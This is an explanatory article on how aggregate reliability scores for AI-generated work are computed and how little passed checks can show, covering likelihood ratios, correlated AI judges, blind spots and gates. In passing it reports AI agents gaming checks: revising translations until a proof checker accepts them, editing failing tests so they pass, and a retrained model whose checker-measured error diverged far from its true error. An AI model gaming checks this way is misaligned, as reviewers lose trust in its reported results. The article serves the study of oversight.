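# Communicating aggregate reliability scores for AI-generated work to human reviewers

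## What an aggregate reliability score is

An aggregate reliability score is a single number that a tool computes from several automated checks on a piece of AI-generated work. Each check tests one property, such as whether a file opens or whether a figure matches its source, and returns pass or fail. If a report passes nine of ten checks, for example, the tool might display "90%". A human reviewer sees the score and then accepts, changes or rejects the work.

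The reviewer needs to know whether the work is sound. Work is faulty if it contains an error that would make a careful reviewer send it back, and otherwise it is sound. A wrong profit figure makes a report faulty however well it reads, but a clumsy sentence does not. Reviewers easily take a score of "90%" as telling them whether the work is sound, when it may mean only that the work passed nine of the ten tests somebody chose to run.

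### Why reviewers get scores

AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it. This is easiest to see in software, where every proposed change is recorded. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The measure of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is added to the product. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

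The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though many defects never lead to a revert. These figures come from one company that is unusually keen on AI and has no cap on its tool budget, so they are probably above the industry average.

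Similar pressure exists outside software. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review when AI makes papers easy to write, cites publishers' figures showing that submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025, and that the share of review invitations scholars accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The acceptance figures start years before chatbots could draft a paper, so AI may not be the main cause of the fall, but the extra papers arrive when willing reviewers are already scarce.

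The evidence from finance comes from companies that sell software to finance departments, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a Sage poll in which 48% of finance professionals spent 15 or more hours a week on verification. In a Workiva survey covered in FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, outside audiences or the board.

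Reviewers who don't have time to check everything can use a score to sort their work, and toolmakers have begun to include such assessments by default. Since September 2026, every review by GitHub's Copilot assistant has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The assessment doesn't count toward the approvals a change needs, but administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that does.

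### Scores in use

Greptile's *Anatomy of a Review* describes a "confidence score" from 0 to 5 that the company's AI code reviewer attaches to each pull request. Greptile pairs each score with a meaning and an action (quotation marks show the company's own wording):

| Rating | Stated meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | "Production ready" | "Merge" |
| 4/5 | Small flaws remain | Fix them, then merge |
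| 3/5 | Problems in how the change is built | Deal with the comments before merging |
| 2/5 | Serious bugs | Rework the change |
| 0/5 or 1/5 | Critical faults | Rethink the whole approach |

The score is based on graded judgments of the severity and number of issues found, the complexity of the change, and how well the new code fits existing patterns. Beyond summarizing those judgments, the top row also includes a claim that the code is "Production ready" and an instruction to "Merge". Greptile adds that the same 3/5 should cause more worry in code that handles payments than in an internal script, so reviewers have to supply that context themselves. Customers can also let the tool approve changes automatically after a clean 5/5, but Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* recommends this only for low-risk changes.

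KeepVigil scores AI-generated pull requests from 0 to 100 using "9 independent signals", so that users "merge with evidence, not blind trust". Its GitHub listing leaves out what the signals are, whether each is pass-or-fail or graded, and how much each one counts. A reviewer who sees 78 therefore cannot tell from the score what went wrong. Calling the signals "independent" is also a strong claim, because nine signals that all miss the same faults provide less evidence than nine independent ones.

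Renovate proposes updates to the outside packages that a piece of software depends on. Its *Merge Confidence* score uses words, labeling each update Low, Neutral, High or Very High. The updates are mostly ordinary software releases, and the label does not depend on whether an AI wrote them. Renovate keeps the algorithm private, but the inputs are the age of the release, the share of the package's users who have adopted it, and the percentage of updates, across many projects, after which users' own tests still passed. Unlike a plain 0 to 100 scale, this one has a label, Neutral, that covers updates with too little data to judge.

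*The PR quality score* describes a score that comes almost entirely from pass-or-fail results. The open-source project Postiz uses 36 detectors to look for signs of low-effort or machine-generated contributions, such as an empty description or new code without tests. A pull request starts at 100 and loses 10, 20 or 30 points for most detectors that fire, depending on the detector's weight. Postiz calls the number "triage, not judgement" and says that it does not assess whether the code is correct, and that a sloppy thousand-line change with a properly completed form can score well.

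### A financial brief and ten checks

An invented example illustrates how such scores differ. An AI model writes a financial brief, a few pages on a company's results with figures from its public filings. A tool then runs ten checks on the draft, two strong and eight weak.

| Checks | Pass rate, sound drafts | Pass rate, faulty drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (2): figures match the cited filings; claims are supported by the sources | 95% each | 40% each |
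| Weak (8): file opens; sections present; length; links resolve; spelling; house style; chart labels; date format | 95% each | 90% each |

Before any check runs, 70% of drafts are sound. All these rates are made up for illustration and describe no real tool.

A check's true-accept rate is the share of sound work it passes, and its false-accept rate is the share of faulty work it passes. The 70% is the base rate, the share of work that is sound before any check. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the true-accept rate divided by the false-accept rate, and it measures how many times as likely a pass is for sound work as for faulty work. For a strong check it is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. For a weak check it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass on spelling is very little evidence that the work is sound. Failures also have likelihood ratios. Failing a strong check is twelve times as likely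 for faulty work as for sound work (0.60 against 0.05), and failing a weak check is twice as likely for faulty work (0.10 against 0.05).

The arithmetic below assumes that among sound drafts, and likewise among faulty ones, the result of one check gives no information about the result of another. Real checks often violate this assumption. Correlated checks tend to miss the same faults, so a second pass adds less evidence than the first. Two checks that rely on the same language model are a likely example. A blind spot is a kind of fault that none of the checks in use can catch. If the brief leaves out a lawsuit that threatens the company, all ten checks can still pass, because every figure may match its filing and every claim may have its source.

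### Four meanings of "90"

On the simplest reading, 90 is the share of checks passed: nine out of ten, each counting the same.

An aggregate score could instead be the share of checks passed, weighted by importance. Google's Lighthouse, a tool that audits web pages, calculates its accessibility score this way. Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse accessibility score* describes it as a weighted average of pass-or-fail audits. A button without an accessible name lowers the score more than three times as much as headings in the wrong order (the weights are 10 and 3), and a page on which only some buttons have names gets no credit for that audit. Chrome for Developers cautions that even a score of 100 does not guarantee that the page is accessible.

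A third possibility is that the score is the probability that the work is sound. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* interprets its document-reading service's scores for single extracted fields this way, so a value scored at 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency. For whole pieces of work, this means that work scored at 90% turns out sound 90% of the time. Readers cannot tell from a number's format whether it is meant as a probability. LandingAI's document extraction product also reports confidence between 0 and 1, but Ragsdale, in *Introducing Confidence Scores*, warns that the number "is not a probability of correctness". Its scores support only a ranking, in which an item at 0.80 is less certain than one at 0.95.

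Finally, 90 could be the share of the content that is correct. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a support score that loosely approximates the fraction of claims in a text that a given set of reference passages supports. The service treats each sentence as one claim and gives no credit for partly supported claims. In Google's example, a two-sentence answer scores 0.54 when it correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* but lists its stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The service checks claims against the supplied passages, so a claim that repeats an outdated passage would count as supported.

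Two drafts of the financial brief show how much these readings can differ. Draft A fails only the date-format check, and Draft B fails only the check that figures match the filings. In this example, the firm's weighted score gives 30 points to each strong check and 5 to each weak one.

| What the number measures | Draft A: wrong date format | Draft B: figures do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 90% | 90% |
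| Share of weighted importance satisfied | 95% | 70% |
| Probability that the draft is sound | about 91% | about 42% |
| Share of content that is correct | unknown | unknown |

The probabilities come from counting cases in 10,000 drafts, of which 7,000 are sound and 3,000 faulty. About 221 of the sound drafts would fail only the date-format check (7,000 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05), as would about 23 of the faulty ones (3,000 × 0.40² × 0.90⁷ × 0.10). A draft with Draft A's results is therefore sound in about 221 cases out of 244. Draft B's results would also appear in about 221 sound drafts, because each check fails sound drafts at the same rate. But they would appear in about 310 faulty ones (3,000 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.90⁸), so a draft with those results is sound in about 221 cases out of 531.

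Draft A's 91% probability of being sound is close to its displayed score of 90% only by coincidence. If 30% of drafts were sound before checking, the same check results would give a probability of about 64%. A reviewer who sees "90%" without learning which check failed also has to average over all the ways a draft could fail one check. At the original base rate of 70%, about 73% of drafts that pass exactly nine checks are sound, so the score tells the reviewer little more than the base rate does.

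The results also do not measure how much of the content is correct. If the brief contains 40 figures, the figures check fails whether one is wrong or 30 are, so Draft B's figures might be 97.5% correct or 25% correct. Even a high percentage of correct figures does not make a draft sound, since a brief with 39 correct figures and the wrong net profit is faulty.

Draft B scores 90% because the scoring rule allows compensation, meaning that passes on some checks can make up for a failure on another. Here, correct spelling and working links offset figures that do not match. Designers commonly prevent this with gates or blockers. A gate is an unweighted check that a draft must pass before it receives any score, while a blocker is a weighted check whose failure caps the score at a set maximum.

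### Relying on a score

A reviewer can rely on a score too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output or verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) connects these errors to what Parasuraman and Riley in 1997 called the misuse and disuse of automation. It distinguishes reliance from trust. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a hurried reviewer may accept a draft scored at 90% without much believing the number.

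The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It covers two mistakes. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, as when nobody asks about the missing lawsuit after ten passes. Or the reviewer may follow wrong advice, and approve a figure that the tool passed even though the filing open on the next screen gives a different one. Researchers can measure how often such mistakes happen with planted errors, which are faults they deliberately put into work to see how many of them reviewers find.

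## What passed checks show about correctness

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Before a tool can check a statement, somebody has to turn the statement into something the tool can run. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, therefore distinguish three things. The claim is what the author states in words, tables or formulas. The artefact is what the tool runs, such as a statistical script, a simulation or a formal theorem. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted".

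A well-tested tool reliably reaches the right verdict on an artefact, but that doesn't ensure the artefact is the right one for checking the claim. Suppose the financial brief gives the company's net profit as $40 million. The tool looks for a profit figure in the filing, finds an operating profit of $40 million, and passes the brief. But net profit, which is what remains after interest and tax, was $31 million, so the brief is wrong.

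Mathematics has well-documented cases of errors that passed a check, even though its checking tools are very strict. When the proof-checking program Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it may not be the statement the mathematician wrote. Eigner and colleagues cite work by Bastounis and colleagues on a published Lean version of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in which one estimate used m + 5 derivatives instead of m + 4. In another case, a translation replaced "odd" with "prime" and Lean still accepted the statement. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful, so people will need to find some of these mismatches.

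Eigner and colleagues expect the same pattern elsewhere. A script may run a different statistical test from the one the paper describes, or exclude different data. Such mismatches are more likely when an agent keeps revising its translation until the tool accepts it.

This distinction affects how to measure a check's error rates. Lean's false-accept rate is close to zero if its verdicts are compared only with the formal statements it received, but if they are compared with the theorems that mathematicians meant, every mistranslation counts as a false accept. Reviewers need the second rate because they are judging the work rather than the artefact that Lean checked.

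### What one result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a check result on the probability that work is sound. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the work is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty. At a base rate of 70%, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio of the result

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives this rule for automated checks on AI output. For a failure, the likelihood ratio is the share of sound work that fails divided by the share of faulty work that fails. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. The two kinds of check on the financial brief give these results:

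| Result | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the draft is sound | Probability that the draft is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | – | 2.33 | 70% |
| Passes a strong check | 2.38 | 5.54 | 85% |
| Fails a strong check | 0.083 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Passes a weak check | 1.06 | 2.46 | 71% |
| Fails a weak check | 0.50 | 1.17 | 54% |

For both kinds of check, a failure changes the probability that a draft is sound much more than a pass does. One reason is that passes are common. A strong check passes 78.5% of all drafts, sound and faulty together. The average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the original 70%. Because passes are more common, a pass raises the probability by only 15 points, while a failure lowers it by 54.

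A pass can multiply the odds that work is sound by at most one divided by the check's false-accept rate. For a check that passes 40% of faulty work, that limit is 2.5, even if the check never fails sound work. The strength of a failure as evidence depends mainly on how rarely the check fails sound work. Suppose the strong check's true-accept rate rose from 95% to 99%. A pass would then multiply the odds by 2.48 instead of 2.38, but a failure would be 60 times as likely for faulty work as for sound work, up from 12 times.

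Very strict checks reverse the pattern. If a check fails half of all sound work and 99% of faulty work, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 50, and a failure only halves them. Overly strict checks are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in which automated tests grade AI-written code, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so working code fails. Others cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete code passes.

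The rates in the brief are invented, but researchers have measured similar ones. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave an AI reviewer 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 real software issues. After applying stronger tests and rechecking every label, the researchers counted 35 as correct and 55 as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, able to read the code and run its own tests, passed 33 of the correct patches and 26 of the wrong ones. Its true-accept rate was therefore 94% and its false-accept rate 47%, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of about 2, slightly below that of the brief's strong checks.

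About 83.3% of Django patches that pass the original tests also pass the stronger ones. Starting from that base rate, a pass from the AI reviewer raises the probability that a patch is correct to 90.9%, and a rejection lowers it to 35%. Roughly one rejected patch in three would therefore be correct, even though a rejection is fairly informative, because the base rate is high.

For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the original issue may not require the behavior that the failing test checks. The reviewer may therefore have been right to accept some of them, and its actual false-accept rate may be lower than 47%.

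### Why false-accept rates vary

A check's false-accept rate depends heavily on what the check examines. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to programs after updates to the software they depend on. Such updates can change a program's results without causing an error message. In one case, Python's addition function began returning slightly more accurate totals, which no longer matched those stored in a ledger. The researchers assembled possible repairs from fragments of code and ran them all, so they could count exactly how many wrong repairs each check accepted.

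A check on typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the update's release notes, cut that to 6.5%. The check rejected only about 1% of correct repairs, so the extra input raised the likelihood ratio of a pass from about 2.4 to about 15. At the brief's base rate of 70%, a pass with a ratio of 15 would give a 97% probability of correctness, so one well-chosen test can be stronger evidence than all ten of the brief's checks together.

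The false-accept rate also depends on who or what wrote the work. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had one fixed AI model check answers to school mathematics problems from models of increasing size. The checker passed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were harder to spot. The models were small and fairly old, and the false-accept rate leveled off among the largest. Still, a rate measured on last year's model may understate the rate for this year's.

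Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they had models write whole programs. The unusual input cut false accepts to about 11% for two open-weight models, but only to 48% for the commercial model GPT-5.6-luna. The 48% figure is based on a small sample because GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs.

A stronger checker can accept fewer wrong answers but also reject some correct ones. When Rajput and colleagues used a better model as the checker on harder mathematics problems, the false-accept rate fell from 42% to about 5%. But the better model rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about one in seven correct answers.

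### Several checks with independent errors

The example assumes that the check results are independent, so the likelihood ratios multiply when the brief passes more than one check. Two strong passes multiply the odds by about 5.6, raising the probability from 70% to 93%. The eight weak passes together multiply the odds by only 1.54, less than a single strong pass, and on their own would raise the probability from 70% to 78%. All ten passes multiply the odds by about 8.7, raising the probability to about 95%.

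Counting drafts gives the same answer. Of 10,000 drafts, 7,000 are sound, and about 4,191 of those pass all ten checks (7,000 × 0.95¹⁰). Of the 3,000 faulty drafts, about 207 pass all ten (3,000 × 0.40² × 0.90⁸). So about 4,191 of the 4,398 drafts with a perfect score are sound. But about 40% of sound drafts fail at least one check, and a reviewer who insisted on a perfect score would send them back.

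Aksu shows that if checks are independent and each has a likelihood ratio above one, reliability rises quickly with the number passed. The likelihood ratios multiply, so a designer can take their logarithms to get weights that add. From a base rate of 70%, five passes on strong checks would raise reliability above 99%. With weak checks, it would take 70 passes, and only about 3% of sound drafts would pass them all.

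### Correlated checks

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of this assumption, in which programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault. Programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way.

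Automated checks can share causes of error too. Even when checks call different language models, those models may have learned from similar data. Checks may also share an input. If the tool drops a minus sign when it extracts text from a filing, the figures check and the support check can both pass a profit that was really a loss. Some faults are also harder to detect than others, whatever does the checking.

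Suppose half of all faulty drafts have obvious faults, which a check passes 10% of the time, and half have subtle faults, which it passes 50% of the time. The check's overall false-accept rate is 30%. Five out of six of the faulty drafts that pass have subtle faults, so a second check with the same pass rates will pass 43% of them instead of 30%. After five such checks, 1.6% of faulty drafts remain, more than six times the 0.24% expected if the checks' errors were independent.

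Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this idea into a general model:

1. Each faulty piece of work has its own probability, α, of passing a check. Obvious faults have an α near 0 and subtle ones an α near 1.
2. For a given piece of work, the checks then pass or fail independently, so the probability of passing all k of them is αᵏ.
3. Averaging αᵏ over all faulty work gives mₖ, the share of faulty work that passes k checks.
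4. If sound work always passes, which is Han's starting simplification, Bayes' rule gives the probability that work is sound after k passes. With a base rate of p, it is p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × mₖ).

If every fault has the same α, the model reduces to multiplying likelihood ratios. If α varies, more faulty work gets through, because the work that survives the early checks is mostly work with a high α. Han expresses this variation as the correlation between two checks' results on the same faulty work. A correlation of 0 means α does not vary, and a correlation of 1 means all faulty work either fails the first check or passes every check.

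Han's main numerical example uses a base rate of 50%, an average false-accept rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3. The last column below, derived from Han's formulas, shows how often the latest check accepts faulty work that has passed all the earlier ones.

| Checks passed | Probability sound, independent checks | Probability sound, correlated checks | Latest check's false-accept rate, correlated checks |
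|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

With one check, correlation makes no difference. With five, someone who assumes the checks are independent would expect 0.24% of the passing work to be faulty, but the true figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. With ten, the true figure is about 3,000 times the estimate that assumes independence. The tenth check catches only 14% of the faulty work that reaches it.

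More checks can even lower the probability that passing work is sound. In a second example, Han no longer assumes that sound work always passes, and lets the true-accept rate vary from one piece of work to another. Some sound work, such as correct code in an unfamiliar style, keeps failing checks. With an average true-accept rate of 67%, the probability that passing work is sound peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. By then, the checks have removed most of the sound work, while the least detectable faults remain.

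Han has tested this theory only on simulated data, where the method recovered the built-in correlation and predicted the results of five checks almost exactly. That confirms the mathematics but does not show how strongly real checks correlate. The model also treats checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one language model better than the ten different checks on the brief. Its practical advantage is that the correlation is fairly easy to estimate. A team can collect work it knows to be faulty, run the same check twice on each piece, and see how often both runs pass.

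For the brief, the effect is modest because only two of the checks are strong. If the results of those two had a correlation of 0.3 on faulty drafts, the second would pass 58% of the faulty drafts that had passed the first, instead of 40%. Passing both would then raise the probability that the brief is correct from 70% to 90%, compared with 93% if the checks were independent.

### The ceiling set by blind spots

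Faults in a blind spot, such as the missing lawsuit, have an α of 1, so they limit what any number of passes can show.

Suppose that a share s of faulty work lies in the blind spot. As checks accumulate, they catch more and more of the other faulty work, but they never catch this share. The value mₖ therefore falls toward s and no lower. Putting s into Han's formula gives the highest probability that passes can ever reach:

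ceiling = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × s)

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 drafts of the brief are sound and 300 are faulty, and that 30 of the faulty drafts have no fault except a missing fact, which the checks can't detect. Even if the checks caught every other fault and never failed a sound draft, they would pass 730 drafts, including those 30. At most 700 ÷ 730, or about 96%, of the drafts that pass would therefore be sound. Passing every check can multiply the starting odds that a draft is sound by at most 1 ÷ s, where s is the share of faulty drafts whose only fault is a missing fact. Here s is 10%, so the odds can rise at most tenfold.

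The ten actual checks would fall short of that ceiling. If blind-spot drafts pass every check as often as sound ones, and the average rates from the example stay the same, ten passes give about 93% instead of 95%. Another formatting check would barely help. A check that compared the brief with the legal proceedings listed in the company's filing could raise the ceiling by reducing s.

Blind spots are difficult to measure. Han simulated one case in which 10% of faulty work always passed, and another in which the same share passed each check 97% of the time. At Han's base rate of 50%, passed checks can raise the probability that work is correct to at most 91% in the first case, but there is no such ceiling in the second. The two cases looked almost identical with five results for each piece of work, and telling them apart took about 50 results per piece.

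The pass rate cannot show errors that the checker misses. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrections to answers that a checker had rejected, and used the same checker to monitor quality. The error rate stayed near 3% according to the checker, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the known answers. This was a single training run with small models, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

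### How correlated AI judges are

Many checks are now verdicts from a language model, and researchers have begun to measure how often these AI judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

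The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli uses a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02%.

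Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, since the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised it. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are minority opinions. But even on the sentences that at least 80% of annotators classified the same way, the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 independent votes.

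Kohli's judges include older models such as GPT-4o. Newer judges are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave only 1.41 effective votes. Ten weaker open-weight judges had an error correlation of 0.21 and gave about 3.5 effective votes. Combining strong and weak judges raised the number to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three strong judges alone was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the combined group.

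These correlations cover all of a judge's errors, while Han's covers only faulty work that passes, so the numbers aren't interchangeable. They still make independent errors a poor default assumption for any score that combines several AI judges.

One check can also repeat a mistake across a batch. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used an automatic checker to score eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics questions. The checker's errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight results provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of this correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others. A figures check that misreads one number in an unusual format could likewise misread all 40 numbers in the brief.

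Agreement is even weaker evidence that the claim was correctly translated into the artefact. Eigner and colleagues point out that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. They argue that agreement supports a verdict only when the tools use different kinds of evidence, such as a formal proof and a numerical calculation, and that it never shows that the tools checked the right claim.

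### What passing tests show about AI-written code

Software offers the best evidence from real work, because projects keep both their tests and the changes that people accepted. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the new code is run by a project's existing tests, using 213 Java and 1,664 Python changes that AI agents had written and open-source projects had merged. The tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. For 64.8% of the Python changes, they executed none of the changed lines.

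A test cannot detect a fault in a line that it never runs. If a fault lies entirely in such lines, the test suite is as likely to pass with the fault as without it, so the likelihood ratio of the pass is 1. Where agents added or changed tests, average coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, though coverage did not rise in most of these cases. Error-handling code was especially poorly covered, with more than 80% of its lines untested in both languages. The figures cover only projects that the researchers could build and run, and may differ for others.

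A test can also run a line of code without checking its result. A useful test compares the output with an expected value, which programmers call an assertion. A test without an assertion passes as long as the program doesn't crash. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched 86,156 sets of changes that agents had made to test files and found weak assertions or none in 80.2% of them. The search covered only the changed lines, so it missed assertions already in the file. Among entirely new test files, which don't have this problem, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and newer agents may write better tests.

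Stricter tests show how much wrong code weaker ones let through. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stricter tests on 11,041 AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. One task involved sending a database password to a program that accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so they missed 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number.

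The 19.8% probably overestimates the share of faulty work. Shen and colleagues used the same stricter tests, and an AI model compared those tests with the original issues. It judged that the issue clearly required the tested behavior for only 6 of 52 wrong patches. A careful reviewer would not necessarily send back a patch for failing a requirement nobody stated.

In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past, and approved only 68% of them. Dividing a model's merge rate by this human baseline gives its adjusted rate, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a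 model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the share of AI-written changes that maintainers would merge averaged about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. The reasons included code that failed to fix the problem, code that broke something else, and poor code quality. Only some of these rejections involve faults in the sense used for the brief, since a maintainer may reject working code for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The gap is therefore better evidence about whether tests predict acceptance than about whether they detect errors.

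The researchers list several caveats. The agents had a single attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers normally get. The maintainers worked without their usual automated tools, on old issues whose accepted solutions they might have recognized. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the 68% baseline shows that maintainers' own decisions vary considerably. The gap may have been widening over time, but the researchers consider the evidence weak.

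The models are also old by now. The most recent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so these results don't show how large the gap is for current models. Newer models may write cleaner code that maintainers accept more often. They may also make subtler mistakes, as the larger models did in the experiments by Rajput and colleagues, and tests are most likely to miss subtle mistakes.

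## Combining results: weights, gates and caps

### The weighted sum

Tools usually combine check results with a weighted sum. Each check has a weight, and the score is the weight of the checks that the work passed, as a percentage of the total weight:

score = 100 × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of check i, and cᵢ is 1 if the work passes that check and 0 if it fails. With equal weights, the score is the percentage of checks passed.

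Statisticians have long used weighted averages to build indices that rank countries by competitiveness or innovation. According to the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008), the main weakness of this method is compensation, meaning that a high value on one indicator can offset low values on others. In the handbook's example, one country has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another has 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights, both get the same score, although their social conditions would be very different.

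The OECD points out that weights in a weighted sum act as rates of exchange between checks, although people tend to think of them as measures of importance. Suppose the figures check on the financial brief has a weight of 5 and the other nine checks have a weight of 1 each. Passing five formatting checks is then worth as much as passing the figures check. A draft that fails only the figures check scores 64 out of 100, and so does a draft that fails only five formatting checks.

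A weighted sum also assumes that the value of passing one check never depends on the results of the others. That is unrealistic for a brief, because correct chart labels are worth little if the chart shows the wrong numbers.

Equal weights have these problems too. They are also a choice of weights, and they give the most weight to whichever properties have the most checks. Eight of the brief's ten checks are weak, mostly about presentation, so those eight determine 80% of an equally weighted score.

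### Geometric means and minimums

The geometric mean, which for four values is the fourth root of their product, allows less compensation. The country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 scores 2.14, while the other still scores 6. Improving a low value also raises the geometric mean more than improving a high value by the same amount. If each country raises its second value by one unit, the first country's score rises by 19% and the other's by 4%.

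With pass-or-fail checks, however, the geometric mean is too harsh. It multiplies the results together, and a failure counts as 0, so a single failure makes the whole score 0. The minimum, which sets the score equal to the worst result, does the same. Drafts A and B each pass nine of the ten checks, but both would get 0, as would about 40% of all sound drafts.

Both rules become more useful if the tool first groups the checks and calculates a percentage for each group. Here the two strong checks form an accuracy group and the eight weak ones a presentation group:

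| | Draft A: wrong date format | Draft B: figures do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy group | 100 | 50 |
| Presentation group | 87.5 | 100 |
| Ordinary mean of the two groups | 94 | 75 |
| Geometric mean of the two groups | 94 | 71 |
| Minimum of the two groups | 87.5 | 50 |

Most of the improvement comes from the grouping, which raises the accuracy checks' share of the score from a fifth to a half. The geometric mean lowers Draft B's score by only another 4 points. The minimum lowers it more, but would also give a score of 50 to a draft with perfect figures and four presentation failures.

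### Blockers and gates

Blockers and gates let a designer limit compensation for particular checks. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use both to grade AI-written code on 100 programming tasks. An engineer who knows the codebase writes each task and its criteria. The score follows three rules:

1. If the code fails any gate, it scores 0.
2. If it passes the gates but fails a blocker, it gets the weighted sum or the cap, whichever is lower. A typical cap is 60%.
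3. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum.

One gate requires the agent to leave the project's existing tests unchanged. Without it, an agent could get a good score by editing a failing test until it passed.

Applied to the two drafts, the rules give very different scores:

| Scoring rule | Draft A: wrong date format | Draft B: figures do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90 | 90 |
| Weight 5 for the figures check, 1 for the rest | 93 | 64 |
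| Equal weights, with the figures check as a blocker capped at 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Equal weights, with the figures check as a gate | 89 | no score |
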